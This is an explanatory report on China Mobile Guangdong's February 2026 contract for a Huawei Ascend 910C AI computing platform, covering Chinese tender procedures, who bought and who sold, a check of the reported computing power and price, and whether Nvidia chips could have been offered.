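# China Mobile's February 2026 data center contract using Huawei AI hardware instead of Nvidia

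## The contract, the companies and the chips

In February 2026 the Guangdong provincial company of China Mobile, China's largest telecom operator, won a contract worth 155 million yuan (about $22 million) for an AI computing platform. The platform uses Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and the project excludes imported equipment. TechNode, an English-language news site on Chinese technology, reported the award on 9 February in one short paragraph, crediting the Chinese outlet TechWeb. The deal has since usually been summarized as China Mobile choosing Huawei over Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market for AI chips. However, reports differ on whether China Mobile was the buyer or the seller, and the company that wins a contract is normally the seller.

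### The three companies

China Mobile is one of three state-owned operators that run most of China's phone and broadband networks. The other two are China Telecom and China Unicom, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China’s telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson*. China Mobile has 2.77 million 5G base stations and a gigabit broadband network that covers 530 million households, according to TelecomLead's *China Mobile Reports Stable Revenue Growth in 2025*. Its 2025 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were 338.9 billion yuan, or roughly 155 million yuan every four hours. The February contract is small for the group, though it may matter more to a provincial company. China Mobile Guangdong is one of many such companies, which deal with local customers and sign contracts in their own names.

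The group has also become a large computing business. Its data centers have more than 1.5 million standard server racks, according to TelecomLead, and it continues to add sites. Jiangsu government's *One-Billion-Yuan AI Computing Center Project Launched in Taizhou* (2026) describes one that will hold over a thousand servers. Telco Magazine's *How China Mobile's Global Intelligence Centre Powers AI* describes another in Hong Kong, meant for AI models with hundreds of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers). Li's *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift* (2026) reports that the group's chairman, Chen Zhongyue, expects its AI computing capacity to double in each of the next two years. The plan for 2027 sets aside more than 100 billion yuan for AI computing infrastructure.

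China Mobile buys AI hardware on a very large scale and also sells computing to others. In the autumn of 2026 it ordered 20,480 AI chips, with switches and storage, for about 11.6 billion yuan, according to 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. It is the seller in 上海市浦东新区大数据中心's *中国（上海）自贸区基础云平台2026年建设项目的合同* (2026), a contract to supply a cloud platform in Shanghai's free-trade zone to a data center belonging to the Pudong district government. For 50.7 million yuan, China Mobile Shanghai designs the system, provides and installs the equipment, tests it and supports it afterwards. Seeing China Mobile's name beside a sum of money and a list of hardware therefore does little to show whether it is buying or selling.

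Huawei's ties to the state carriers long predate the AI boom. Ren Zhengfei founded the company in Shenzhen in 1987 to sell telephone exchange switches, and the carriers have long been an important source of its revenue, according to South China Morning Post's *Huawei wins lion’s share of China Mobile’s 5G base station contracts*. The contracts in that headline covered 86,980 base stations for 2023 and 2024. Today Huawei also designs the Ascend family of AI chips, builds servers around them and makes OceanStor data storage. It can supply most of a data center. Techzine's *Huawei gets deeper into AI data centers with computing platform service* describes a package that runs from facility design to liquid cooling and cabling. Huawei says it has delivered more than 130 AI data center projects worldwide.

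China Mobile Guangdong won a contract for a platform specified as a whole Huawei system, not just Huawei chips. TechNode's list of equipment includes Huawei chips, a Huawei link between them, and Huawei storage.

Nvidia, a California-based company, designs graphics processing units, or GPUs. It first sold them for video games. Drawing a three-dimensional scene means doing the same simple calculation for millions of points at once, and AI models need much the same kind of arithmetic. Nvidia also benefits from CUDA, its software for programming the chips. Developers wrote most AI code for CUDA first, so customers who switch to another company's chips also have to adapt their programs.

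Nvidia also sells networking equipment, and buyers can mix its products with those of its rivals. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, records a medical AI purchase at Peking University that included an Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), said in the autumn of 2026 that the company's Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei based the claim on figures it gathered itself, and it concedes in its press release that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is hard to measure.

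### What an AI data center contains

The Ascend 910C and Nvidia's GPUs are both AI accelerators, chips built to do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training adjusts a model's parameters using example data, and running the model uses those parameters to produce an answer. Most of the work in both consists of multiplying long rows of numbers together and adding up the results. Few of these calculations depend on one another, so a chip can do many of them at once if it has enough arithmetic units. A laptop's main processor has a handful of powerful cores that work quickly through many kinds of instructions, while an accelerator has thousands of simpler units that multiply and add in parallel.

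Accelerators sit on cards inside servers, next to ordinary processors that assign them work. A server commonly holds eight cards. When China Mobile bought Ascend machines in August 2026, it ordered 3,840 cards in 480 computing nodes, or eight per node, according to 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The links between accelerators matter nearly as much as the accelerators. The largest models now have trillions of parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, far more than the memory of any single accelerator, so engineers split the model across many chips. The chips must then keep passing intermediate results to each other, and their arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. A supernode reduces this waiting by joining many accelerators with links so fast that they work as one large machine. In Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global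 AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*, Xu describes supernodes and clusters as the only way around the limits of China's chip manufacturing. If each chip is weaker, Huawei needs to connect more of them. The platform in the contract China Mobile Guangdong won uses a link that TechNode calls the Lingqu interconnect bus.

Storage holds the training data, the finished models and the copies of half-trained models that engineers save in case a run fails. Some of it must be fast and some only needs to be large. The February platform has both, with OceanStor A800 for fast storage and OceanStor Pacific 9550 for bulk. Fast storage can also reduce the accelerators' work. China Mobile's Hubei company and Huawei tested the A800 with Ascend machines and a program that manages saved intermediate results, and announced up to a 372% improvement in the rate at which a model handled long texts, according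 to Telecoms Chamber's *Huawei and China Mobile Hubei Complete China’s First Carrier Industry Validation*. This is a best-case figure from a vendor's announcement, but it shows why a buyer might want storage and accelerators from the same maker.

One layer of the machine's software divides the hardware among users and jobs. Another translates AI programs into instructions for a particular chip. For this second layer, Huawei offers CANN as its alternative to CUDA, as TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* explains.

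*项目需求书*, the requirements for an AI computing project in a district of Shenzhen, covers labour as well as equipment. It requires the supplier to provide AI servers, general-purpose servers and three types of network switch. The supplier must also plan the system, mount and wire the equipment, test it, train the staff and maintain everything for three years.

Contracts bundle these parts differently, so comparing their headline prices can be misleading. The 20,480-chip order that 智东西 described included 448 switches and 82 sets of storage. But in October 2026, China Mobile invited bids separately for AI storage, seeking 640 sets at up to 2.34 billion yuan, as C114通信网's *23.35亿元！中国移动智算存储集采，规模为640套* (2026) reported. A price per chip from a contract that includes storage and three years of maintenance will look high next to one from a contract for servers alone.

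### FLOPS and FP16

Engineers rate accelerators in FLOPS, short for floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation, and an operation is a single multiplication or addition. Suppose a tiny part of an AI model takes three inputs, 2, 5 and 1, and multiplies them by three parameters, 0.5, 0.2 and 3, before adding up the results:

(2 × 0.5) + (5 × 0.2) + (1 × 3) = 5

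That takes three multiplications and two additions, or five operations. Someone who does the sum on paper in five seconds works at one FLOPS. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, enough to do the sum 200 trillion times. An exaFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS, or a million trillion operations a second.

FP16 means that the machine stores each number in 16 bits, or two bytes, which is enough for about three significant digits. For example, π (3.14159...) is stored as 3.140625. AI models mostly tolerate this rounding because each result depends on very many small contributions, and shorter numbers need less memory and circuitry. Many accelerators use 8 bits where they can, which roughly doubles their FLOPS rating. A FLOPS figure is therefore close to meaningless unless the precision is given. Even then, it is usually a theoretical peak, and real programs run slower because the arithmetic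 units spend part of their time waiting for data.

Chinese public buyers use the same units. The information center of the Guangxi regional government (广西壮族自治区信息中心, 2026) drew up a tender (a formal invitation to bid) for AI computing services, and its larger requirement was at least 354 petaFLOPS at FP16. TechNode puts the platform in the contract China Mobile Guangdong won at 160 exaFLOPS (160,000 petaFLOPS) at FP16.

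### Why the choice of chip is political

The contract was worth only 155 million yuan, but it made the news abroad because the US and Chinese governments both treat AI accelerators as strategic goods. The United States restricts the sale of advanced accelerators to China, partly out of concern that they will serve the Chinese military, and C4ADS notes that the controls also cover the networking equipment that makes many chips work as one. Washington has also barred Huawei from buying advanced chips off the shelf. Beijing does not want the country's computing to depend on a supplier that a foreign government can cut off, and it presses buyers to use domestic hardware. *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance* (Liu, 2026) reports this pressure on the carriers. The pressure extends well beyond AI chips. The Next Web (2026) described a China Telecom order for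 ordinary servers as a direct swap away from the kind of processors that Intel and AMD make. In this context, any Chinese purchase of Ascend chips can easily be seen as a loss for Nvidia.

Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found that Chinese research facilities were still acquiring Nvidia products despite US export controls. Chinese buyers also have domestic alternatives to Huawei. Kunlunxin, a chip designer 59% owned by the internet company Baidu, won orders worth over 1 billion yuan for China Mobile's AI projects, according to The Standard's *Baidu chip design unit Kunlunxin wins over 1 billion yuan orders*. Its chips are compatible with CUDA. A rule against imported equipment would exclude Nvidia but leave a buyer several Chinese makers to choose from, so it cannot by itself explain why a platform runs on Huawei's Ascend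 chips.

### What to settle before accepting the summary

"China Mobile chose Huawei over Nvidia" packs several claims into a few words, and each needs checking.

1. Who paid whom? China Mobile Guangdong may have acted as an integrator, a company that wins a contract and assembles other makers' equipment into a working system. In that case the choice of Huawei may have been the customer's.
2. Are the reported size and price believable? TelecomLead gives 92.5 exaFLOPS as the AI computing capacity of the entire China Mobile group, well short of the 160 that TechNode reports for this one platform.
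3. Could a bidder have offered Nvidia chips at all? Nobody chooses one product over another that was never on the table.
4. How does a system of Ascend 910C chips compare with what Nvidia makes, and what does a user give up or gain by taking it?
5. Do the state carriers and other Chinese buyers usually purchase this way, or was the contract an exception?

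## Who bought, who won and who supplied the hardware

China Mobile Guangdong was probably the seller in the February 2026 deal, since TechNode wrote that it "won" the contract. TechNode did not name the customer, and it is unclear whether the customer or China Mobile Guangdong chose Huawei's chips. A Chinese tender normally produces documents that would answer both questions.

### From tender notice to contract

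A tender begins when the buyer, or an agent working for it, posts a notice online with the project's name, the buyer, the deadline for bids and usually the budget. 广西壮族自治区信息中心 (2026), the Guangxi regional government's information center, released a draft with the deadline left blank before it opened its tender for AI computing services. The center budgeted 71.96 million yuan for the whole purchase. For the largest part, it set a price ceiling of 41.94 million yuan and barred joint bids.

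The buyer attaches its technical requirements to the notice. These can be neutral between makers, such as a minimum number of petaFLOPS, or so specific that only one maker's products fit. This attachment is the most useful document in the series for finding out who chose the hardware.

Bidders have at least 20 days to respond. Each bid contains a price, a technical plan and the makes and models on offer. In a May 2026 declaration, on page 283 of its paperwork, China Mobile Guangxi lists the servers it is offering to a public buyer and the factories that make them. It makes none of the servers itself; one model comes from Beijing, another from H3C in Hangzhou and another from a plant in Wuxi. Outsiders seldom see this much detail because buyers don't usually publish whole bids.

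A panel then scores the bids. In August 2024, a school in Foshan, Guangdong, bought teaching instruments, exam terminals and laboratory benches from the local branch of China Mobile Guangdong for 1,145,990 yuan. According to Moomoo (2024), an investor news feed, the branch ranked first with 92.54 points: 49.60 for its technical offer, 18.00 for its business record and terms, and 24.94 for price.

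The price score gives away something about the losing bids. Under finance ministry rules, the lowest price gets full marks and the others lose points in proportion. The rules also require price to carry at least 30 points out of 100 when a public body buys goods. If the school used that minimum, then:

24.94 = 30 × (lowest price ÷ 1,145,990)

The lowest price works out at about 953,000 yuan, so China Mobile's winning bid was about 20% higher. The actual gap may have been smaller, because panels reduce small firms' prices before scoring them. The cheapest bidder often does not win a Chinese tender, and carriers' local branches also sell goods such as laboratory benches when customers want them.

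In many tenders the buyer next publishes a ranked list of candidates, so that rivals can object before the result is final. News of a "win" often comes out at this stage. Hangzhou Pingzhi Information Technology, a listed company, told investors that it was a candidate for a China Mobile computing cluster project worth about 137 million yuan. Its *Notice of Candidate for Bid Winner Announcement* (2026) warns that the award and the amount remain uncertain.

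The award notice shows who won and the price, and may also list the equipment. For example, a December 2022 notice on Fudan University's website shows that Alibaba Cloud won a 25 million yuan contract for a cloud platform. It lists four brands, including Alibaba Cloud's own and H3C, and gives the servers' model number. C4ADS used such procurement documents to identify the Nvidia switch at Peking University. But an award notice doesn't usually show whether the buyer asked for a brand or the winner proposed it.

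Finally, the two sides have 30 days to sign a contract. It sets the terms for payment, delivery, testing and penalties, but often lists the hardware only in an attachment.

A confirmed sale to a public body doesn't always mean that other companies competed for it. In 上海市闵行区大数据中心's *区大数据中心专线短信租用项目(移动)(2026年9月至2027年8月)*, a district government's data center in Shanghai invites only China Mobile Shanghai to provide network access, for up to 736,000 yuan.

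### Two laws, depending on the buyer

The Government Procurement Law is one of China's two main laws on public purchasing. It applies when government bodies, public institutions such as state schools and hospitals, and some other organizations spend public budget money on items that are on an official list or above a set value. China Mobile is state-owned, but it is a company spending its own revenue, so the law does not cover its purchases.

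The Tendering and Bidding Law applies to tenders no matter who holds them. It requires a tender for certain construction projects and for the important equipment used in them. State-owned companies hold their tenders under this law, as do government bodies when they hold tenders for building works.

The Government Procurement Law is meant to control how public bodies spend their budgets, so whether it applies depends on who the buyer is, regardless of who owns the seller. A China Mobile company can therefore bid under either this law or the Tendering and Bidding Law, but as a buyer it is subject only to the latter.

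In July 2026 China Mobile posted a tender on its own procurement website to buy 3,840 AI accelerators built into supernodes, according to C114通信网's *中国移动人工智能超节点设备集采，规模为3840卡* (2026). Four weeks later 快科技 reported that the group had published the evaluation results. By contrast, when the Pudong district's data center bought its cloud platform from China Mobile Shanghai, the contract cited the Government Procurement Law in its opening lines.

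The type of buyer affects where to look for the February award. If the customer was a public body, a government procurement site should have an award notice listing the winner, price, main models and panel members. A state-owned company would more likely have used its own site or a commercial tender platform, and might have published only the winner and price. The type of buyer is also relevant to why the project excluded imports, since different buyers face different rules.

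TechNode's equipment list is as detailed as one in a government award notice, although a press release could have supplied it just as well.

### A contract with China Mobile as the seller

The Pudong contract names the district government's data center (上海市浦东新区大数据中心) as Party A and China Mobile Shanghai as Party B. In Chinese contracts of this type, Party A is normally the customer. For example, an AI server contract in Shanghai labels ShanghaiTech University "buyer" and China Telecom's Shanghai branch "seller". It defines Party B as the winning supplier that delivers the goods, and the contract price as what the purchaser owes that supplier.

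The 50.7 million yuan price is all-inclusive. China Mobile Shanghai receives 80% once the data center has approved its delivery report and invoice, and the other 20% after the system passes final inspection. If it delivers late, it loses 0.5% of the value of the late items for each week of delay, up to 5% of the contract price. It cannot subcontract any of the work without the data center's written consent, and it remains responsible for whatever its subcontractors do. These terms make the carrier responsible, as the integrator, for making the whole system work, including parts made by other companies.

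The main text of the contract identifies who paid whom but names no hardware maker. It leaves the configuration, models, quantities and unit prices to the attached tender and bid documents. For the February deal, we know whose chips were used but not who paid whom.

China Unicom's Shanghai branch also has a contract with the Shanghai Pudong New Area Big Data Center (上海市浦东新区大数据中心) for the same platform, worth 51,956,800 yuan. Readers who saw a report of only one of the two contracts would think that one carrier had won the whole platform at about half its real cost. The 155 million yuan in the February report could likewise be one part of a larger project.

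It can be hard to tell who owns the machines. The contract transfers the system to the data center and reserves no rights for China Mobile, as in an ordinary sale. But it also sets a one-year service period, starting when China Mobile delivers each service, which is more like renting.

### What nobody has published about the February award

Ordinary web searches turn up neither the award notice nor the TechWeb report that TechNode cited, though a Chinese news archive or procurement database may well have both. Until one of them is found, the only public account of the deal is TechNode's single paragraph, which omits most details about the companies' roles.

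| Missing fact | Where it would normally appear |
|---|---|
| The buyer and the project's official name | Tender notice and award notice |
| The budget ceiling | Tender notice |
| Whether the buyer asked for Ascend chips | Technical requirements |
| Rival bidders | List of candidates, if the buyer published one |
| Partners in a joint bid | Award notice and contract |
| The delivery date | Tender notice and contract |

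The project's official name would be especially useful, because Chinese project names often include the customer's name. TechNode gives only a description, "a computing power service support platform".

### "Won", "its" and "bought"

TechNode's wording leaves it unclear whether China Mobile was the buyer or the seller. The article says China Mobile Guangdong "won" the contract, which makes it the seller. But it also says the contract is for "its large-scale computing platform", and the headline has China Mobile signing a deal for its own platform, as a buyer would. Later summaries dropped "won", kept "its", and described the deal as a purchase.

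The first possibility is that "won" is right and "its" is a mistake. A translator condensing a long Chinese project name could easily attach the platform to the wrong organization. In that case, an outside customer paid China Mobile Guangdong to build the platform, and who chose Huawei depends on the technical requirements. If they specified Ascend chips, the customer chose Huawei. If they specified only a certain amount of computing power from domestic equipment, China Mobile Guangdong made the choice when it wrote its bid.

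Buyers can also choose Huawei without ordering from it by name. In its 2025–26 tender for AI computing equipment, China Mobile set aside one package for machines that work with Huawei's CANN software, so it had decided on the chip before companies bid. According to MLex, a news service that covers regulation, three companies that build servers around Huawei's processors won the package.

If "its" is right and "won" is the mistake, China Mobile Guangdong was the customer, and the popular summary at least has the buyer right. Some other company must then have won the contract, and it may not have been Huawei, which often leaves the bidding to partners. The Next Web's *China Telecom's $1.7bn server deal hands Huawei a big win* (2026) reported that Huawei did not bid for a large China Telecom server order, which went mostly to firms linked to Huawei. This reading also requires TechNode to have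 confused the buyer with the winner, even though the usual Chinese term for winning a tender, *zhongbiao*, applies only to the supplier.

Both words could also be accurate if China Mobile Guangdong owns the platform and sells computing time on it. The customer would be buying computing as a service, as Guangxi's information center set out to do. China Mobile Guangdong would have won that contract and placed another, for the hardware, with Huawei or a Huawei partner. Or the customer could be another company within the China Mobile group. If China Mobile Guangdong was selling a service on machines it owned, it probably had the most say over the hardware, within any limits the tender set.

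The first reading is the most likely. "Won" is the report's main verb and a standard procurement term, and a hurried editor could have gotten a small word like "its" wrong. China Mobile's provincial companies also often sell systems to public bodies. But one translated paragraph is weak evidence, and a copy of the award notice could show that this reading is wrong.

On any of these readings, Huawei made the hardware, which is a separate role from winning the contract. Several companies can stand between a chip designer and the people who use its chips. The Standard reported that Kunlunxin's direct customers for its China Mobile orders were firms such as H3C and ZTE, which supply the carrier. If China Mobile then builds a platform for a city government, the chip passes through Kunlunxin, a supplier such as H3C, and China Mobile before it reaches the city. The Ascend 910C chips in the February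 project may have come directly from Huawei or through a server maker; TechNode does not specify which.

### The purchase dated November 2025

*China Mobile's AI Data Center Energy Efficiency Strategy 2026*, a web page from the market intelligence company Enki AI, includes a similar deal with an earlier date. A table on the page lists a $22 million purchase of Huawei's Ascend chips by China Mobile in November 2025. The table cites a truncated headline about China Mobile buying Huawei chips "over Nvidia".

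This table entry could be the February deal with the wrong date. The sums match to the nearest million dollars, and the page mentions another event from February 2026, so someone was still editing it that month or later. The page also dates a different China Mobile project with Huawei to November 2025, and whoever filled in the table could have copied that month by mistake.

A separate award is still possible. China Mobile and its subsidiaries sign many contracts, and $22 million is an ordinary contract size for them. The article behind the headline has not been found, so nobody can check its date or whether it concerns China Mobile Guangdong.

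Keeping the two separate is safest. Adding them could count one contract twice and put China Mobile's Huawei purchases at $44 million. Treating them as the same deal would make the headline look like a second source for the claim that China Mobile was the buyer, when it may only be a loose paraphrase of the report that China Mobile Guangdong won.

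## Checking the reported computing power and price

TechNode's two main figures for the contract China Mobile Guangdong won, 160 exaFLOPS and 155 million yuan, cannot both be right. Reaching 160 exaFLOPS at FP16 would take about 205,000 Ascend 910C chips. The price would then be about 756 yuan ($107) per chip, with nothing left for servers, cables or storage. Most likely someone wrote exaFLOPS instead of petaFLOPS, a unit a thousand times smaller. Even for 160 petaFLOPS the price is high, and published prices account for only a little over half of it.

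### How fast one 910C is

Huawei has published little about individual Ascend chips, so the 910C's rating has to come from indirect evidence. The simplest route starts with CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei supernode containing 384 of the chips. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System to rival Nvidia’s most advanced AI* cites early reports that it delivers 300 petaFLOPS:

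300 ÷ 384 = 0.78 petaFLOPS per chip

The 300 petaFLOPS figure is for BF16, another 16-bit format, which accelerators usually handle at the same speed as FP16.

A second estimate comes from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team at Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow. The team measured how fast each chip could read prompts for the AI model DeepSeek-R1. They got 6,688 tokens (fragments of words) a second, or 4.45 for each trillion operations a second of the chip's rated speed. Dividing 6,688 by 4.45 gives a rating of about 1,500 trillion operations a second, or 1.5 petaFLOPS. The team used 8-bit whole numbers, and chips typically work half as fast at 16 bits, so the FP16 rating would be about 0.75 petaFLOPS.

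The older Ascend 910B provides a third check. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) uses an outside estimate of 0.4 petaFLOPS for that chip, give or take 6%. The 910C contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). If each die is about as fast as a 910B, the 910C would reach about 0.8 petaFLOPS.

None of these figures is an official rating, but they agree to within a few percent, which is close enough to check for a thousandfold error.

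### Why 160 exaFLOPS is impossible

At 0.78 petaFLOPS per chip, the sums are:

160,000 petaFLOPS ÷ 0.78 = about 205,000 chips

155,000,000 yuan ÷ 205,000 = about 756 yuan per chip

China Mobile paid about 336,000 yuan per card for its Ascend machines in August 2026. At that price, 205,000 cards would cost about 69 billion yuan. Even if the contract price were a hundred times higher, at 15.5 billion yuan, it would cover less than a quarter of that amount, so a mistake in the price is an unlikely explanation.

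The chips would also have been very hard to find. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Huawei had deployed just over 300 of its Atlas 900 supernodes across more than 20 customers by September 2025, or about 115,000 chips at 384 per supernode. The platform would have needed 533 such supernodes.

In the first week of February 2026, days before TechNode's report, a 30,000-card site began trial operation as China's largest pool of domestic AI computing, according to 网信产业动态周报, a Chinese industry bulletin. A platform nearly seven times as large would surely have received more than a paragraph of coverage. It would also have exceeded the combined computing power of all three state carriers. Their total had only recently passed 100 exaFLOPS, according to Wallstreetcn's *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025).

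In Shenzhen, in the same province, an Ascend 910C cluster of 11,000 petaFLOPS opened beside an earlier Ascend cluster of 3,000, according to AI Newspaper Today's *China Powers Up First 10,000-Chip AI Supercluster Built Entirely on Huawei Ascend*. Together they provide 14,000 petaFLOPS, or 14 exaFLOPS. A 160-exaFLOPS platform would be more than eleven times as powerful as both clusters combined, while a 160-petaFLOPS platform would have about 1% of their computing power.

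### Why 160 petaFLOPS is more likely

Chinese tenders often abbreviate the units. The Guangxi Zhuang Autonomous Region Information Center (广西壮族自治区信息中心), for example, asked for "354PFLOPS（FP16）". A translator or editor could easily change one letter by mistake and turn PFLOPS into EFLOPS, a unit 1,000 times larger.

With the smaller unit, the platform needs about 205 chips at roughly 756,000 yuan ($107,000) each. That is a plausible size for one regional customer, and less than half of what Guangxi wanted. If the supplier rounds the 910C's rating to 0.8 petaFLOPS, 25 servers of eight chips give exactly 160 petaFLOPS. This match is only weak evidence for the smaller unit, since many other round totals would also fit a whole number of servers.

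A wrong unit is a simpler explanation for the 160 exaFLOPS figure than the possibility that it describes something larger than the purchase, such as a long-term target for the wider platform this project supports. TechNode presents the figure as the performance this project will deliver, and it is well above the capacity of the whole China Mobile group.

### What other buyers paid

The price of 756,000 yuan per chip is about 2.7 times what Baidu reportedly paid for Ascend hardware in 2023. Baidu ordered 1,600 Ascend 910B chips for 200 servers at about 450 million yuan, or about 281,000 yuan per chip, according to TweakTown's *Baidu turns from NVIDIA AI GPUs, begins ordering Huawei's AI chips*, which cites Reuters. However, the 910B is only about half as fast as the 910C. Per petaFLOPS, the February platform's price is 969,000 yuan, about 1.4 times the roughly 703,000 yuan Baidu paid.

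The AI developer DeepSeek is reportedly buying 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips for an estimated $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026). The February price per chip is nearly seven times that, but DeepSeek's order is for a different chip and is hundreds of times larger, and the estimate may cover chips alone. AsiaAI.FYI drafts its summaries with AI and took this one from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

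China Mobile's own purchases are a better guide because they cover working Ascend supernodes and date from the same year. According to 快科技, it bought 6,208 cards in April 2026 for 2.06 billion yuan and 3,840 in August for about 1.29 billion before tax. Both purchases averaged a little over 330,000 yuan per card. In August, the price per card was about 323,000 yuan in the larger package and 369,000 in the smaller one.

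The largest August winner, Changjiang Computing, will receive over 700 million yuan including tax for its 1,920 cards, according to 证券时报's *超7亿元！长江计算中标中国移动人工智能超节点设备采购项目*. The pre-tax figure was 621 million yuan, so tax adds about 13%. Including tax raises the average August price to about 380,000 yuan per card, which is the fairer comparison if the 155 million yuan price includes tax, as Chinese contract prices usually do.

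| Purchase | Chip | Yuan per chip | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 contract, at 160 petaFLOPS | Ascend 910C | 756,000 | Whole platform, with storage |
| Baidu, 2023 (TweakTown) | Ascend 910B | 281,000 | Chips for 200 servers |
| DeepSeek, 2026 (AsiaAI.FYI) | Ascend 950DT | About 113,000 (estimate) | Possibly chips alone |
| China Mobile, April 2026 (快科技) | Ascend, model not named | 332,000 | Supernodes |
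| China Mobile, August 2026 (快科技) | Ascend, model not named | 336,000 before tax | Supernodes |

### Where the rest of the money could have gone

At the August price with tax, 205 cards in working supernodes would cost about 78 million yuan. That leaves 77 million for everything else in the February contract.

Some of the money paid for storage. C114通信网 reported a price ceiling for China Mobile's October 2026 storage tender that works out to about 4.1 million yuan per set, including tax. The February platform has a fast storage system and a bulk one, so two sets at that price would cost about 8 million yuan. Storage alone would account for the gap only if the customer bought about 19 sets. That would be a lot for 205 chips, since China Mobile's autumn order had 82 sets for 20,480 cards, or one set for every 250 cards.

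The same order had one network switch for every 46 cards, which suggests about five for the February platform. Five switches are unlikely to cost tens of millions of yuan.

The autumn order also had a high all-in price. One winner, a subsidiary of the camera maker Dahua, will receive about 2.63 billion yuan for 4,096 cards and their share of the switches and storage, according to 智东西. That is about 642,000 yuan per card, only 15% below the February figure. China Telecom's November tender for 5,248 AI servers and related equipment has a ceiling of 25.79 billion yuan including tax, according to Caixin's *中国移动、中国电信相继启动大规模超节点集采* (2026). If each server holds eight cards, that allows up to 614,000 yuan per card. However, China Mobile's tender was for "new-generation" machines, which may use faster and more expensive chips than the 910C. These prices make the February figure of 756,000 yuan per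 card seem less unusual, but they don't explain why it was that high.

Software and services could account for much of the remainder, since part of their cost is the same whether a system has 200 chips or 2,000. This can distort a price per petaFLOPS, which varied almost fourfold between the two lots in Guangxi's tender. The larger lot, which includes 500 terabytes of fast storage, has a ceiling of about 118,000 yuan per petaFLOPS. The smaller lot combines 35 petaFLOPS with 640 terabytes of storage and has a ceiling of about 435,000 yuan per petaFLOPS. Guangxi was buying computing as a service, so neither figure is a fair price for owning the machines.

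The supernodes and two sets of storage leave about 69 million yuan, or some 45% of the February price, unexplained. That amount could include years of maintenance, a large software package, extra storage or a sizable profit for China Mobile Guangdong, but we can't divide it up without an itemized price list.

The chip count could also be wrong. A full supernode of 384 chips at the August price would cost about 146 million yuan, and two sets of storage would bring the total to 154 million, almost exactly the contract price. But that machine would deliver 300 petaFLOPS, not 160. The price match may well be a coincidence, since the number of storage sets is a guess and the August cards may not be 910Cs. Still, the number 160 could be wrong as well as the unit.

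### The most that $22 million could buy

There is also a way to set an upper limit without deciding which unit TechNode meant. Suppose the whole budget went on bare chips at DeepSeek's reported price:

$22,000,000 ÷ $16,000 = 1,375 chips

1,375 × 0.78 = about 1,070 petaFLOPS, or roughly one exaFLOPS

That is less than 1% of 160 exaFLOPS, even with generous assumptions. The calculation assumes the buyer gets the bulk price of an order for 160,000 chips and pays nothing for servers, networking, storage, labour or tax. It also combines the estimated price of a 950DT with the speed of a 910C. If the 910C sold for half as much, the limit would double to about two exaFLOPS. Reaching 160 exaFLOPS would still require chips to sell for $107 each.

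China Mobile's August price, including tax, gives a more realistic limit. At that price, the full 155 million yuan would buy about 408 cards, or about 320 petaFLOPS, and no separate storage.

### Comparing FLOPS figures

Many published figures for Huawei's newer machines use lower precision than FP16. The Ascend 950 chips deliver up to 1 petaFLOPS at 8 bits and 2 petaFLOPS at 4 bits, according to Converge Digest. For Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which would have more than 524,000 of these chips, Capacity's *Huawei Connect 2025 showcases AI's future with all intelligence vision* gives 524 exaFLOPS at 8 bits and 1 zettaFLOPS, or 1,000 exaFLOPS, at 4 bits. Comparing either figure with an FP16 rating would make the newer machine look faster than it is relative to the other. But switching precision changes a rating by a factor of two or four, so it cannot explain a thousandfold error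 in the February report.

Some makers also publish "sparse" ratings, which assume that the chip can skip certain multiplications by zero. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* notes that the sparse rating of one accelerator from the American chip maker AMD is exactly double its ordinary "dense" rating. A similar difference may affect the Shenzhen figures. At 0.78 petaFLOPS each, 10,000 chips would deliver 7,800 petaFLOPS, not the 11,000 reported. Either the cluster has about 14,000 chips and "10,000-card" is approximate, or its operators calculated the total another way.

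Actual speed is lower than any of these ratings. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs at least 74 billion operations. At the speed Zuo and colleagues measured for reading prompts, each 910C did about 0.5 petaFLOPS, or a third of its 8-bit rating. When writing answers, each chip generated only 1,943 tokens a second, or about a tenth of the rating. Engineers had tuned the software for this machine, so an ordinary customer would probably get lower speeds. If the same fractions held at FP16, a 160-petaFLOPS platform would do roughly 15 to 55 petaFLOPS of useful arithmetic while running such a model.

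## Whether Nvidia chips could have been chosen

Nvidia was almost certainly not an option for the contract China Mobile Guangdong won. The project excluded imported equipment, and nobody has reported a losing bid with Nvidia chips. US law began allowing limited sales of some of Nvidia's better chips to China on 15 January 2026, but none had arrived under that change when TechNode reported the award less than four weeks later. Beijing had also reportedly told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Of these barriers, only the import exclusion was reported specifically for this project.

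### What the import exclusion rules out

If a tender excludes imports, the panel rejects any bid that offers an imported product and does not score its price or technical plan. A preference for domestic goods is milder because it lets imported products compete, though at a disadvantage.

Chinese government buyers routinely exclude imports. The Government Procurement Law requires public bodies to buy domestic goods unless they can't get what they need in China on reasonable terms. A public body that wants an imported product generally needs approval from a finance department first. Many tender notices therefore include a standard line that the buyer won't accept imports, and TechNode's wording could be a translation of that line. If so, the customer may never have considered Nvidia.

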